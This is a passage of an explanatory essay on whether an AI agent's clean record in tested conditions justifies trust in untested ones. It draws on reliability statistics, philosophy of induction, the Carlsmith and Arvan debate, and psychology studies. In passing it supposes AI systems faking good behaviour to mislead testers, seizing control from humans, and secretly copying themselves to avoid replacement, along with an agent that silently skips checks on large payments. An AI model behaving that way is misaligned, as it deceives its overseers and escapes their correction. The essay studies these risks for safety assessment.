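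The stake has to be small enough that one slip in a heavily weighted condition cannot push the gambler into debt. If no weight exceeds *B*, the largest safe stake is 1/*B*. After *n* clean tasks the gambler has (1 + *u*/*B*)^*n* dollars, which reaches 20 when *u* is about 3*B*/*n*, or *B* times the rule of three's 3/*n*. The full method averages over many stakes and starting points, so its ceiling for a clean record is somewhat higher.

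Li and colleagues require the tester to know the weights and to have an upper limit on them. The tester can guarantee a limit of *B* by drawing a share 1/*B* of the test tasks from the target mix. If one test in five comes from that mix, no condition can be more than five times as common in use as in testing, and every condition that occurs in use has some chance of being tested. A company with an archive of claims from its large accounts could do this.

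### A bound that does not need the weights

Machine-learning theorists have a different bound for a program that learns from one set of cases and then works on another. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads

target error ≤ observed error + ½*d* + λ.

The **observed error** is how often the program's decisions are wrong under the old mix. For the refund agent this is close to zero.

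The **divergence**, *d*, measures how much the two mixes differ with respect to the set of decision rules under consideration. Any two rules in the set disagree on some fraction of claims under the old mix and some fraction under the new one. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. Estimating *d* requires only a sample of claims from each mix, without the correct decisions. In practice, researchers train a program to tell old claims from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the divergence.

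The last term, **λ** (unrelated to the gambler's stake), is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the set can achieve on the two mixes. If λ is large, no rule in the set works well on both.

This bound does not assume covariate shift, but it can be much looser than the first. Suppose the only change is that euro refunds rise from 5% to 25% of all refunds. After 500 clean refunds, the first bound is 5 × 0.6% = 3%. If the rules can distinguish euros from dollars, ½*d* is 20 percentage points, and the second bound is 20.6% even with λ at zero. The second bound would hold even if every additional euro refund went wrong, although the record shows that the agent handles most euro refunds correctly.

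When the two sets of conditions do not overlap, the bound is usually useless. Suppose all past refunds were below $1,000 and all future ones are above $100,000. A rule that releases everything and a rule that holds anything above $50,000 agree on every past refund and disagree on every future one. This makes ½*d* equal to 1, so the bound is at least 100%, which any error rate satisfies.

If the rules are too crude to tell the two sets apart, the divergence can be small, but λ can still be large. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs such a case. For refunds, suppose every past claim had an odd reference number and was valid, while every future claim has an even number and is fraudulent. Rules that only compare the reference number with a threshold cannot separate odd from even, so *d* is tiny. Yet the best rule for past claims, which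 is to release them all, is wrong about nearly every future one, and λ is close to 1. The manager could not discover this from the claims alone, because estimating λ requires the correct decisions for some target cases.

Covariate shift holds in that example, but only because no claim occurs in both sets. The paper notes that in realistic problems possible cases far outnumber observed ones, so an exact case seldom recurs and almost any pattern of outcomes is compatible with covariate shift. It proves that, without correct answers for some target cases, no learning method can guarantee success when covariate shift holds and only the divergence or only λ is small. Importance weighting doesn't solve the problem either. The paper gives pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

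### Choosing the worst prior

These bounds allow for anything they can't rule out. A manager may have reason to think the agent will do well on new work. Bayesian inference can include that opinion, but it normally requires a complete prior, including parts that no one can check against the record.

**Conservative Bayesian inference** requires an assessor to state only those beliefs that the evidence can justify. The assessor then uses the record to update every prior compatible with those beliefs and reports the least favorable result (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

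Suppose the manager is 80% confident that the agent slips on at most 1 small refund in 10,000, and has no other opinion. After 500 clean refunds, how confident can the manager be that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000? The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, because among the unacceptable rates that one is the most likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives

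(0.8 × 0.9999^500) / (0.8 × 0.9999^500 + 0.2 × 0.999^500) ≈ 86%.

No prior that fits the stated belief gives a lower figure. If the manager only needs the rate to be at most 1 in 100, the same calculation gives 99.8%.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the result is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs, the statistical model, the observations and the claim under assessment. If a stated belief is false, the result may not be conservative.

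### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use the method to carry a safety record from one season to another. A self-driving car has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the frequencies of rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic change. The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, a scenario being a short sequence of traffic events. The assessor states three beliefs:

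- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios
- 80% confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios
- 90% confidence that its summer failure rate is no higher than its winter rate.

The car has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. The paper reports a worst-case confidence of 0.844 with no winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. By the paper's estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one. The paper also reports that the benefit levels off at a value that depends on the stated beliefs and thresholds.

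Without the third belief, the winter record could not raise the worst-case confidence, because the two seasons might be unrelated. The third belief links them but leaves a 10% chance that summer is worse. The following prior fits all three beliefs and shows what can happen to that 10%.

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
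| 10% | every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | zero | just over 1 in 1,000 |

The car in the last row has a fault whose trigger is absent in winter. Clean winter driving rules out the second row and counts against the third, but it can never count against the last, because that car is flawless in winter.

With this prior, the confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios is about 0.827 without winter evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Both are below the published figures, so those appear too high for a true worst case. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence falls to about 0.755. A car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios has only a 37% chance of completing that many without a failure, so the long clean record shifts probability toward the car that is flawless in winter and unsafe in summer.

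In the example, road conditions are adverse in 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. The paper uses this difference to motivate the 90% figure but does not calculate the figure from it. If "adverse" and "ordinary" were the only conditions that mattered, the shares would support a stronger conclusion. Ordinary scenarios would be only 1.06 times as common in summer as in winter, so the summer failure rate could be at most 6% higher than the winter rate, and it would be no higher if adverse scenarios were at least as dangerous as ordinary ones.

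The main doubt is whether the list of adverse conditions includes everything that could make this car fail. For example, crowds of cyclists might be a trigger, and they are more common in summer. Counting rainy days would not reveal that risk. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose, as future work, to base the figure on a measure of how well a set of scenarios represents actual driving. They also note a similar gap in regulation, where several safety regimes accept arguments that a changed system is no worse than the old one without specifying how much weight that judgment should carry once new evidence arrives.

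### When the record contains only easy cases

The calculations so far also assume that each task is an independent draw from the mix the manager has in mind. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when an assessor doubts this. A long run of successes may mean that the software is reliable, or it may mean that the inputs were all easy, either by luck or because the program that generates the tests never produces the inputs on which the software fails.

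In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor even slightly suspects that successes tend to come together, the worst-case confidence first rises with the number of clean tests and then falls. The table shows this for an assessor who sees a 1% chance that the outcomes are completely tied together, so that one success guarantees all the others.

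| Clean tests | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed at least once in a million. If the software had met only easy inputs, a million demands without a failure would be expected, so that is by far the better explanation, even though it started as only a 1% suspicion.

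The result changes if the 75% is confidence that the software has no faults at all. Perfect software can also produce a million clean tests, so the worst-case confidence climbs to about 98.7%. It stays there because further clean tests cannot show whether the software is perfect or the inputs were easy. Salako and Zhao observe that a few failures early in testing can help. If the test outcomes were completely dependent on each other, they would be all successes or all failures, so a mix rules that out.

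Easy inputs create a distribution shift that nobody has noticed. Suppose a clerk takes the awkward euro claims out of the refund agent's queue without telling the manager. The manager may still think that 5% of the tested refunds were ordinary euro claims, and would then calculate *W* as 5, even though the awkward claims never reached the agent and belong in *U*.

### What the log leaves out

A manager can calculate *W* and *U* only if the log records each task's conditions as well as its outcome. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a related gap, where a log counts failures but does not give their type. Its example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

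As long as the record is clean, the assessor needs the same number of clean decisions to reach 95% confidence whether or not the log distinguishes the two types of failure. After a single failure, the numbers differ greatly. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion more to get back to 95%, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. With a weaker starting belief, no number of further clean decisions is enough. A company may therefore not find out that its logs are too coarse until the first failure.

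A clean record can mislead when information about conditions is missing. Salako and Muhammad show that when successes may come in long stretches of benign conditions, worst-case confidence rises and then falls as decisions without failure accumulate. They also discuss Popov's earlier work, in which a worst-case analysis that ignored a car's operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary analysis that included them.

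They recommend tagging each decision with the software version and driving conditions, and assessing one narrow set of conditions at a time, such as dry daytime city driving at 10 to 15 meters per second. The resulting figures apply only until the software or the environment changes significantly. To use them after such a change, an assessor has to add a belief about how the old and new conditions are related, like the "no worse" belief about summer.

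## What could justify trust in conditions that have never been observed?

Philosophers have long asked what could justify the belief that unobserved conditions will resemble observed ones. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004), the philosopher of science John Norton recalls David Hume's 1748 remark that bread has always nourished us but need not continue to. In 1874 the logician William Stanley Jevons warned more generally that a pattern can hold without exception for a long time and then suddenly fail.

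### Green, grue and refunds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with the invented word **grue**. Something is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. A simple rule of induction holds that "some As are B" supports "all As are B". By that rule, the examined emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although they imply different colors for every emerald not examined before *t*.

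The same trick works on the refund agent's record. Blend "checked" and "skipped" into two new words, "chipped" and "skecked", with these meanings:

| Word | Claim up to $100,000 | Claim above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | agent compares it with the invoice | agent compares it with the invoice |
| Chipped | agent compares it with the invoice | agent skips the comparison |
| Skecked | agent skips the comparison | agent compares it with the invoice |

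The agent's 500 small refunds all count as both checked and chipped. The record therefore fits both a sound agent, which checks every claim, and an agent whose claims are all chipped, which would pay $150,000 without checking.

Goodman replied that the obvious objection to "chipped", that its definition mentions an arbitrary sum, applies equally to "checked". Someone who had grown up with "chipped" and "skecked" would define "checked" as "chipped up to $100,000 and skecked above it", and would find our word the suspicious one. The two definitions have the same form, so their form gives no reason to prefer either word.

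Goodman called a predicate **projectible** if observed cases of it support predictions about unobserved ones. In his view, "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because "green" is better **entrenched**, meaning that people have made many more predictions with it, or with words that apply to the same things. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he thought we should reject the one with the less entrenched predicate.

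*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this is not an adequate solution. Entrenchment is an odd basis for trusting a machine, because it is a fact about the people who describe the refund agent, whereas the agent got its habits from its training data. The verdict is also unclear in this case. Accounts departments have worked with approval limits for generations, so "follows one procedure up to a limit and another above it" is a very familiar description to accountants.

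Norton answers Goodman differently. The argument that no account of induction can prefer green to grue requires the two descriptions to be perfectly symmetrical, which they are only if we ignore almost everything else we know. If the symmetry extended to everything we know, Norton argues, we would have good reason to think that "green" and "grue" were two notations for the same facts. In ordinary cases, other facts distinguish them, and a good account of induction can use those facts. The argument therefore works only against accounts that cannot use them, such as the simple rule about As and Bs.

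"Checked" and "chipped" make different claims, since a company that relied on the wrong one could lose $150,000. So the manager should look beyond the list of results for facts that bear on which description is true.

### Local facts

Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), turned this thought into a general theory. He argues that no rule of induction holds everywhere, and that an inductive inference is good only if certain facts hold in its domain. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures.

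The chapter summaries in *The Material Theory* give another case, in which Marie Curie drew a conclusion about the crystals of all radium chloride from only a tiny amount of it. Chemists already knew that a given salt usually crystallizes in a characteristic way, so more samples would have added little.

Whether the refund agent's record on small refunds is evidence about large ones depends on how the agent was built. Suppose its developers wrote an ordinary program that compares each claim with its invoice before it reads the amount. The amount then cannot affect whether the comparison takes place, so 500 small refunds are good evidence about large ones. But if the agent is a language model that learned its job from examples in which nobody checked large sums, the same 500 refunds are no evidence about large ones. If the manager doesn't know which of these is true, the record doesn't justify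 a conclusion either way about large refunds.

This explains where the starting probabilities in the earlier calculations should come from. Two managers who gave the triggered fault probabilities of 5% and 1% could settle their disagreement by reading the training examples, but not by observing more small refunds. Norton holds that we can assess and control the risk in an inference by investigating the facts behind it, and that learning more facts lets us infer further.

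One objection is that we know those facts by induction too. The claim that elements have fixed melting points rests on samples of elements, and that inference depends on further facts. Norton argues that his theory avoids Hume's problem because it does not separate a universal rule of inference from the facts. Whether or not he is right, a manager only needs facts that are better supported than the claim "this agent will check large refunds", which is easier than solving Hume's problem. The order of steps in a short program is such a fact. The claim "the model has understood that invoices matter" may not be better supported, since the evidence for it could be the same 500 refunds.

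### The extrapolator's circle

Medicine faces a practical version of this problem when researchers test chemicals on animals to learn what the chemicals do to people. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks objected in *Brute Science* (1996) that an animal result is a good guide only if the animal resembles humans in the respects that matter to the effect. To know whether it does, researchers would seem to need to know how the chemical works in humans, and if they knew that, they would not need the animal. LaFollette and Shanks concluded that animal studies can suggest hypotheses about people but cannot establish them.

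Daniel Steel called this the **extrapolator's circle** in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The refund manager has the same problem. How the agent handles small refunds is a good guide to how it will handle large ones if it treats them alike, but the direct way to check that is to watch it handle large ones.

Steel replies that one can learn enough about the new case without learning everything about it. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. Researchers had worked out how it causes cancer. The liver converts aflatoxin into a reactive compound, other enzymes neutralize some of that compound, and what remains damages DNA. Mice neutralize it much better than rats do. Researchers could therefore decide which animal was the better guide to people by examining that step in human liver tissue, without exposing anyone to the poison.

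Researchers don't have to compare every step of a mechanism. They can skip the steps already known to be alike in both cases and concentrate on those where a difference is likely. A difference early in the chain also often has to show up later to affect the outcome, so if the same amount of DNA damage appears in both species, researchers can skip many of the comparisons of earlier steps.

The refund agent's work is also a chain of steps. It reads the claim, opens the invoice, compares the two and releases the money. The manager could disconnect the payment system, give the agent a copy of an old $150,000 claim, and watch only whether it opens the invoice. If it doesn't, it can't be comparing the invoice with the claim, and the manager will have found the fault without risking any money.

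A good result would be weaker evidence. The agent might open the invoice and ignore it, so it would be better to check a later step, such as a written note of any mismatch. The agent might also have learned to pay large sums with a tool meant for transfers between branches, in which case a manager who watched only the usual payment tool would see nothing wrong. Steel's shortcut works only if every route to the outcome passes through the step being checked.

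The reasoning is therefore less circular, but still partly circular. Choosing which steps to compare takes prior knowledge of where the two cases could differ. Toxicologists have a lot of this knowledge because livers have a common evolutionary origin and biochemists have studied them for a century. People can list the outward steps a large language model takes, but they understand much less about the computation that leads from one step to the next.

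### When a diagram permits the transfer

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim asked exactly which assumptions are enough. Their theory of **transportability**, set out in *External Validity* (2014), concerns causal findings from one population that someone wants to apply to another. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and New York has a different mix of ages. If age is the only relevant difference, New York can reuse the results for each group and weight them by its own ages:

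effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles) × (share of that age in New York).

To decide whether a finding from one place holds in another, Pearl and Bareinboim require the researcher to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and to mark every variable whose behavior might differ between the two places. By leaving a variable unmarked, the researcher claims that it works the same way in both. Given the diagram, a fixed set of rules determines whether the finding carries over and, if so, by what formula. Pearl and Bareinboim proved that the rules are complete, meaning that if they yield no formula, the diagram and the available data do not determine the answer.

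The same data can support different conclusions under different diagrams. Suppose the trial recorded how well people speak English instead of their age, and the two cities differ in English proficiency. If they differ only because one city teaches more English, and proficiency doesn't change the treatment's effect, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If they differ because one city's population is older, age changes the treatment's effect, and nobody recorded ages, the result does not carry over.

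Such a diagram can sometimes support a conclusion about conditions that never occurred. Suppose the manager believes that large refunds are harder only because their files are longer. Of the 500 small refunds, 60 had long files, and the agent handled all 60 correctly. By the rule of three, its slip rate on long files is below 3/60, or 5%. If every large refund has a long file, and size matters only through file length, its slip rate on large refunds is also below 5%. A manager who treats size as a separate condition gets no limit, because all the new work is then in unobserved conditions.

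The improvement from no limit to 5% comes from assuming that the size of a refund has no direct effect on whether the agent slips, so the diagram has no arrow from one to the other. In the running example that assumption is false, because this agent skips the check whenever the sum is large, however short the file. All 500 refunds are small, so they cannot show whether the assumption holds. Pearl and Bareinboim provide a way to state the assumption precisely enough that someone who knows the agent can dispute it.

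### Arvan's argument

If past conduct always fits several rules, perhaps no amount of testing can establish that an AI system is safe. The philosopher Marcus Arvan defends that conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025). Researchers can examine only a tiny part of the endless prompts and situations a language model could face, and the most important situations are missing. No safety test has shown how a model behaves when it actually has power over humanity, because no model has had such power.

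Arvan's version of grue has two rules: "tell humans the truth", and tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, then lie. Both fit everything observed before that date. He concludes that no research could determine which rule a model had learned until it was too late, and that "aligned" AI, meaning AI guided by human values, is therefore unattainable. He applies the same argument to research that looks inside models, since it also yields only limited evidence. The date has now passed without any model gaining such power, but anyone can restate the rule with a later date.

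The refund record shows that the premise about evidence is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because two rules can fit the evidence equally well without being equally credible. In an essay on how to give advanced AI systems safe motivations, Joe Carlsmith remarks that he can be quite confident that his best friend Bob won't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. A rule that says Bob is kind until next Tuesday fits everything Bob has done so far. Nobody should believe it, because we know a good deal about what makes people kill their friends, and the day of the week isn't one of the causes.

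People can sometimes know how a program will behave in an endless number of situations. The short refund program compares every claim with its invoice before reading the amount, so someone who reads the code can know what it will do with any amount without checking each one. Henry Rice's theorem, known since the 1950s, shows that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behavior, but people can still decide this for many particular programs. The difficulty with language models is that nobody yet understands them as well as that short program, though this doesn't prove that such understanding is impossible.

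Arvan's Scientific American article also claims that if a model were misaligned, we would probably find out only after it had hidden this long enough to cause harm. Supporting that claim requires an estimate of how likely training is to produce each bad rule, not just the fact that there are infinitely many of them, because infinitely many rules can have a very small total probability. As a remedy, Arvan proposes controlling AI as societies control people, with police, armies and social practices that deter misconduct. But predicting that deterrence will work on a powerful AI system also requires extrapolating from limited evidence.

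### Do simpler rules deserve more belief?

The usual way to fill the gap is to give simpler rules more credit beforehand. In a version that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, one writes each rule as a computer program, counts its length *L* in bits, and gives it a starting weight of

2^(−*L*).

Each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its prior weight. If adding "except above $100,000" takes 20 more bits, the rule with the exception starts out about a million times less probable than the rule without it. A clean record doesn't change that ratio, which already strongly favors the rule without the exception.

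A preference for simplicity can make every particular exception incredible and still leave a noticeable chance that some exception exists. It is therefore only partly reassuring to a manager, who is worried about any exception. A century has about 53 million minutes, so naming one of them takes about 26 bits. The rule "tell the truth until this exact minute, then lie" therefore has at most 1/67,000,000 of the weight of "tell the truth". But there are 53 million rules of that form, one for each minute, and together they could have up to 78% of the weight of the plain rule. Each of these rules also has to include the instruction "until some moment, then the opposite". If that takes another 10 bits, their combined weight drops to about 1/1,300 of the plain rule's.

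The rules' lengths also depend on the programming language they are written in. In a language with a built-in command for "chip", the faulty rule would be shorter than the sound one. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount. This hardly matters when there is a great deal of evidence, but the amount can easily exceed 20 bits.

How a trained model behaves in untested conditions depends on what training tends to produce, whatever language a philosopher prefers. Some evidence supports the reply here. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2019 that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. An exception tied to an arbitrary minute is therefore very unlikely, unless something in training pushed the model toward it.

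Training data can provide that push. Suppose the agent learned from examples that included 200 payments above $100,000, all of them unchecked transfers between branches of one company. The rule "always check" is wrong for all 200. If correcting each error takes even one bit, the plain rule needs 200 extra bits, while adding the exception takes 20. The simplest rule that fits the training data therefore includes the exception. But the manager has seen only the 500 small refunds, and the simplest rule that fits those doesn't include it.

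Simplicity also may not determine which exception the model learns. "Skip the check if the sum is above $100,000" and "skip the check if the payee is another branch" fit those 200 examples equally well, and neither is obviously simpler. Only an agent with the second rule would check a supplier's $150,000 claim. Dubiński and colleagues have trained real language models that learned exceptions from their training data.

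The simplicity reply therefore works well against exceptions unrelated to how the agent came to be, such as one for midnight on a chosen date or for suppliers with palindromic names. It is weak against exceptions that follow a pattern in the training data, so a manager who wants to use it should ask what the simplest rule for those data would be.

### Why a few tests are enough for a car

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) note in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a few tests can show a car is safe to drive because it will behave similarly in many other situations. They argue that nobody can assume this of an AI agent with complex behavior. Predicting what such an agent will do across many situations and possible actions takes extensive evidence from a wide variety of situations. A few serious lapses can also make an agent unsafe overall, as when an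 assistant is honest in all but a handful of conversations and empties a bank account in one of those.

Material facts explain the contrast. A car that stops properly from 30 and from 70 miles an hour will almost certainly stop from 50, because engineers know how braking distance depends on speed. Cars do have faults that only certain conditions trigger. Brakes can fade on a long mountain descent, which a week of city driving would not reveal. But engineers know that brakes lose grip when they overheat, so they know to test them hot. A few tests are enough for a car because engineers draw on a great deal of earlier knowledge to choose them.

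For agents built on language models, even choosing what to test is difficult. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly criticize assessments that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In their illustration, a model reads in one paragraph of a questionnaire that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. An agent at work would find the same news in an email, among unrelated material such as lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would mention copying. Similarly, asking the refund agent whether it would check a $150,000 invoice is a poor substitute for putting one in its queue.

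They conclude that the evidence now available seems too limited to justify generalizations about broad traits such as safety. This is a judgment, and they do not calculate how much evidence would be enough. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a point on the other side. He observes that people who worry about AI often treat strange behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He argues that both should count. He thinks current models carry good behavior over to somewhat unfamiliar inputs fairly well, though not perfectly.

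The two positions are compatible. Good behavior in many new conditions is evidence about the next one if there is no reason to think the next one is special, but it is much weaker evidence about a condition that people have kept out of testing for a reason.

### Safe and dangerous inputs

Carlsmith builds his account of AI safety around such a reason. A **dangerous input** is a situation in which an AI system has a real opportunity for seriously harmful "rogue" behavior, in the extreme case taking control away from humans. A **safe input** offers no such opportunity. Developers can train and test on safe inputs, but they need the AI to behave well on dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes".

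Testing the system by offering it the dangerous option is as risky as the real thing, because if the system accepts, it causes the disaster and developers cannot correct the error and try again. The problem is mild for the refund agent. One mishandled claim costs the company $150,000, which it may be able to recover or insure, and the manager can learn from the mistake.

Some dangerous inputs are hard to sample because they do not exist yet, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer or invented a new kind of weapon. Others take months or cost too much to repeat. Fewer inputs are safe as systems become more capable. For a system that is extremely good at manipulating people, even an ordinary conversation may be dangerous. Developers can try to stage a false opportunity, but a capable system may recognize it as false, and some circumstances are far easier to recognize than to fake.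 Carlsmith thinks convincing fakes would help a great deal, but does not think developers can count on them.

He divides the task into four steps. The system must follow instructions on safe inputs. It must not be faking good behavior to mislead people about what it would do later. Its good behavior must then carry over to dangerous inputs. Finally, the instructions must rule out harmful behavior.

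Deception and generalization are separate steps because solving the first does not solve the second. A system with nothing to hide may still behave differently when it first has real power, just as an honest person may. Dangerous inputs are dangerous because something about them is new, and that new element may also change the system's behavior. Carlsmith mentions three ways new conditions could trigger a fault the system never planned: power could corrupt it, new options could expose a weakness in its good habits, or new kinds of reflection could lead it to strange conclusions.

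The separation also affects how developers can test a system. If the system is trying to mislead its testers, its good behavior on safe inputs is suspect evidence. If it is not, developers can learn from how it handles other changes in conditions. In Carlsmith's example, developers have trained an AI system not to press a button that gives it more computing power, even though pressing it would help it with most tasks. The system has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins. To predict whether it will leave the button alone when it does, developers can keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then see how it behaves the first time it meets each group. If it never presses the button, Carlsmith sees strong reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

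The three clean groups supply only part of that confidence. Under the formula for exchangeable kinds, with a uniform prior, three clean groups leave a 1 in 5 chance that the fourth is bad. Almost everyone would put the chance far lower, because we already know that supporting the Dolphins is very like supporting the Jets and has nothing to do with computing power. That background knowledge is one of Norton's local facts, and we lack such knowledge about the step from safe to dangerous inputs. Carlsmith points out that this step may differ in important ways from every change developers can study safely. He knows of no principled way around the problem and thinks some element of stepping into the unknown may always remain.

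The step is less daunting for three reasons. The system only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every conceivable one. A first success is also evidence that the developers' methods work, although each later move into new dangerous conditions is another first try. And developers can avoid changing the system and its conditions at the same time. Carlsmith compares giving a kind and honest person the chance to rob you with doing so after giving that person an untested intelligence-enhancing drug. He recommends making a system more capable only while its inputs are still safe, and testing it again before it receives dangerous ones. By the same reasoning, the company should not install a new version of the refund agent on the day it moves the agent to the large accounts.

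## Does good conduct in ordinary conditions predict conduct under pressure or at high stakes?

Employers have long used people's good conduct in ordinary conditions to predict how they will act when more is at stake. A bookkeeper who has handled petty cash honestly for ten years may take over the payroll, although nobody has seen what they do with large sums. For about a century, psychologists have studied how well such inferences work, and researchers have recently begun to run similar tests on AI models.

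### Honest in one test, dishonest in another

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children believed nobody would find out. In one test, the children answered questions in class, the researchers secretly copied the answers, and the children later marked their own papers using an answer key. Comparing the marked papers with the copies showed who had changed an answer. In other tests, children could peek during a puzzle, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest or pocket a coin.

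Children's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted their honesty in another. The correlation between two different tests averaged about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, which is lower than we would expect if honesty were a single trait. If the scores follow bell curves, a child who was more honest than average in one test had about a 57% chance of being more honest than average in another, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. Children were much more consistent between two tests of nearly the same kind.

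Studies of other kinds of conduct gave similar results. According to Mischel and Shoda's *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), psychologists by then widely accepted that such correlations are low but above zero, but still disagreed about what this meant.

### "If this situation, then that behavior"

Mischel and Shoda thought much of the variation in a person's behavior across situations was itself stable, though it can also be read as noise around stable traits. Two children may look alike on average because they lose their tempers equally often, but one does so mainly when an adult gives a warning and the other mainly when another child teases.

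To test this, observers at a summer camp watched children aged 7 to 13 over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child reacted to five kinds of event: teasing or threats from another child, a warning from an adult, a punishment from an adult, a friendly approach from another child, and praise from an adult. The researchers scored each reaction against what was typical of the other children in that situation. They then split each child's events into two sets and checked whether the child's pattern of scores across the five kinds of event was similar in both.

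If the highs and lows were noise, the correlation between the two patterns would average zero. It averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for helpful or friendly talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult. A second child reacted mildly to warnings and was most aggressive when a peer made a friendly approach. A counselor who had seen the second child only with adults would have had no reason to expect this aggression.

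These patterns resemble triggered faults but are milder, since the children's conduct changed by degrees from one situation to the next. The correlations are also modest. The observers knew each child's pattern only because they had seen the child in all five situations, and they could not have inferred the child's reaction to a sixth.

The pattern can still help if the sixth situation shares a feature with an earlier one. Mischel and Shoda criticize older studies for defining situations by place or activity, such as the playground or an arithmetic test, when children respond to features such as criticism that can occur in any of them. A company could make the same mistake with its refund agent if it defined situations by the company's own divisions, "small accounts" and "large accounts". The agent may respond to the sum, the length of the file or an impatient email, and some of these occur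 in both divisions.

People's own reports of being consistent don't reliably show how they will act in new situations either. In a study of 63 college students, those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their if-then patterns, meaning how they behaved in each particular kind of situation, were much more stable, with a correlation near 0.5. A job candidate who sincerely claims to be consistent may therefore behave the same way each time in each familiar setting, but the claim may still be a poor guide to their behavior in a new one.

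### Milgram's experiments

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, put adults under much heavier pressure than the everyday events the children faced at the camp. He recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and engineers, for what they thought was a study of memory. Each had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and moving up one switch at a time to 450. The other man was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts, this accomplice pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four increasingly firm instructions to get him to continue before giving up.

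In Milgram's obedience experiment, all 40 men went to at least 300 volts on a fake shock generator, and 26 of them went to 450. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict how many people out of 100 would go to 450, and their average answer was 1.2.

If continuing after the pounding counts as the slip, the experimenter's orders are part of the trigger. Few of these men are likely to have faced anything like that before, so even a complete record of their past conduct would probably have contained no such slip. They also did not seem to be acting on a hidden wish to hurt someone, since many sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh as they kept pressing the switches.

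Obedience depended heavily on details of the setting. According to Scientific American, almost every participant went to 450 volts in a pilot study where the learner gave no feedback, but only 40% did when they sat in the same room as the learner. Fewer still did when they had to press the learner's hand onto the shock plate.

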